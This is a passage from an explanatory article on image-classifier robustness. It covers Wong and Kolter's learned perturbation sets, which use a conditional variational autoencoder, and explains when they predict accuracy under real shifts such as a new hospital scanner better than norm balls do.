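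Clean accuracy is therefore a better starting point than perturbed accuracy for predicting accuracy at the new hospital, unless the developer has reason to expect small changes that fall within the norm ball.

### Learned perturbation sets

A tester can keep the search for the worst case but replace the norm ball with changes that occur in practice. Wong and Kolter do this with a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns from examples of inputs before and after a real change. It works as follows:

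1. Collect pairs, such as the same room photographed in two kinds of light.
2. Train an encoder to summarise the difference between the two pictures as a short list of numbers, z, called a latent vector.
3. Train a decoder, g, to reproduce the second picture from the first picture and z. Training also keeps typical values of z close together, so that nearby values correspond to plausible changes.
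4. For a new input x, define the perturbation set as all outputs g(x, z) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

The ball is now in the space of z, so ε limits how extreme the change in lighting can be, not how far the pixels move. A tester can still run PGD, but on z instead of the pixels.

Suppose z is a single number and the decoder multiplies every pixel value by 1 + 0.3z. With |z| ≤ 1, the learned set contains versions of the picture up to 30% darker or brighter, so the brightest pixels can change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An l_∞ ball of radius 0.3 would also include this change, but for CIFAR-10 that radius is larger than the smallest distance between images of different classes. The learned set allows changes of the same size, but only to the picture's overall brightness.

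Wong and Kolter proved that such an autoencoder can meet both of their conditions from the introduction. They learned sets for simple movements of the image, common corruptions and changes in lighting. Training on the corruption and lighting sets made networks more resistant to the worst cases in those sets and also improved accuracy on images that had not been adversarially altered. Adversarial training with norm balls, by contrast, tends to lower clean accuracy.

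Learning the set requires matched pairs of examples that show the shift. A hospital can scan a test object with its old and new scanners, but it can't record the same patient as both a young and an old person. The learned set also covers only the kind of change in the examples, so a set learned from lighting doesn't show how a model will handle a new camera angle. A developer who already has labelled examples from the new scanner can test the model on them directly. The learned set is useful when there are enough pairs to show what the change looks like but too few to measure the error rate, or when the developer wants to know how a stronger version of the same change would affect the model.
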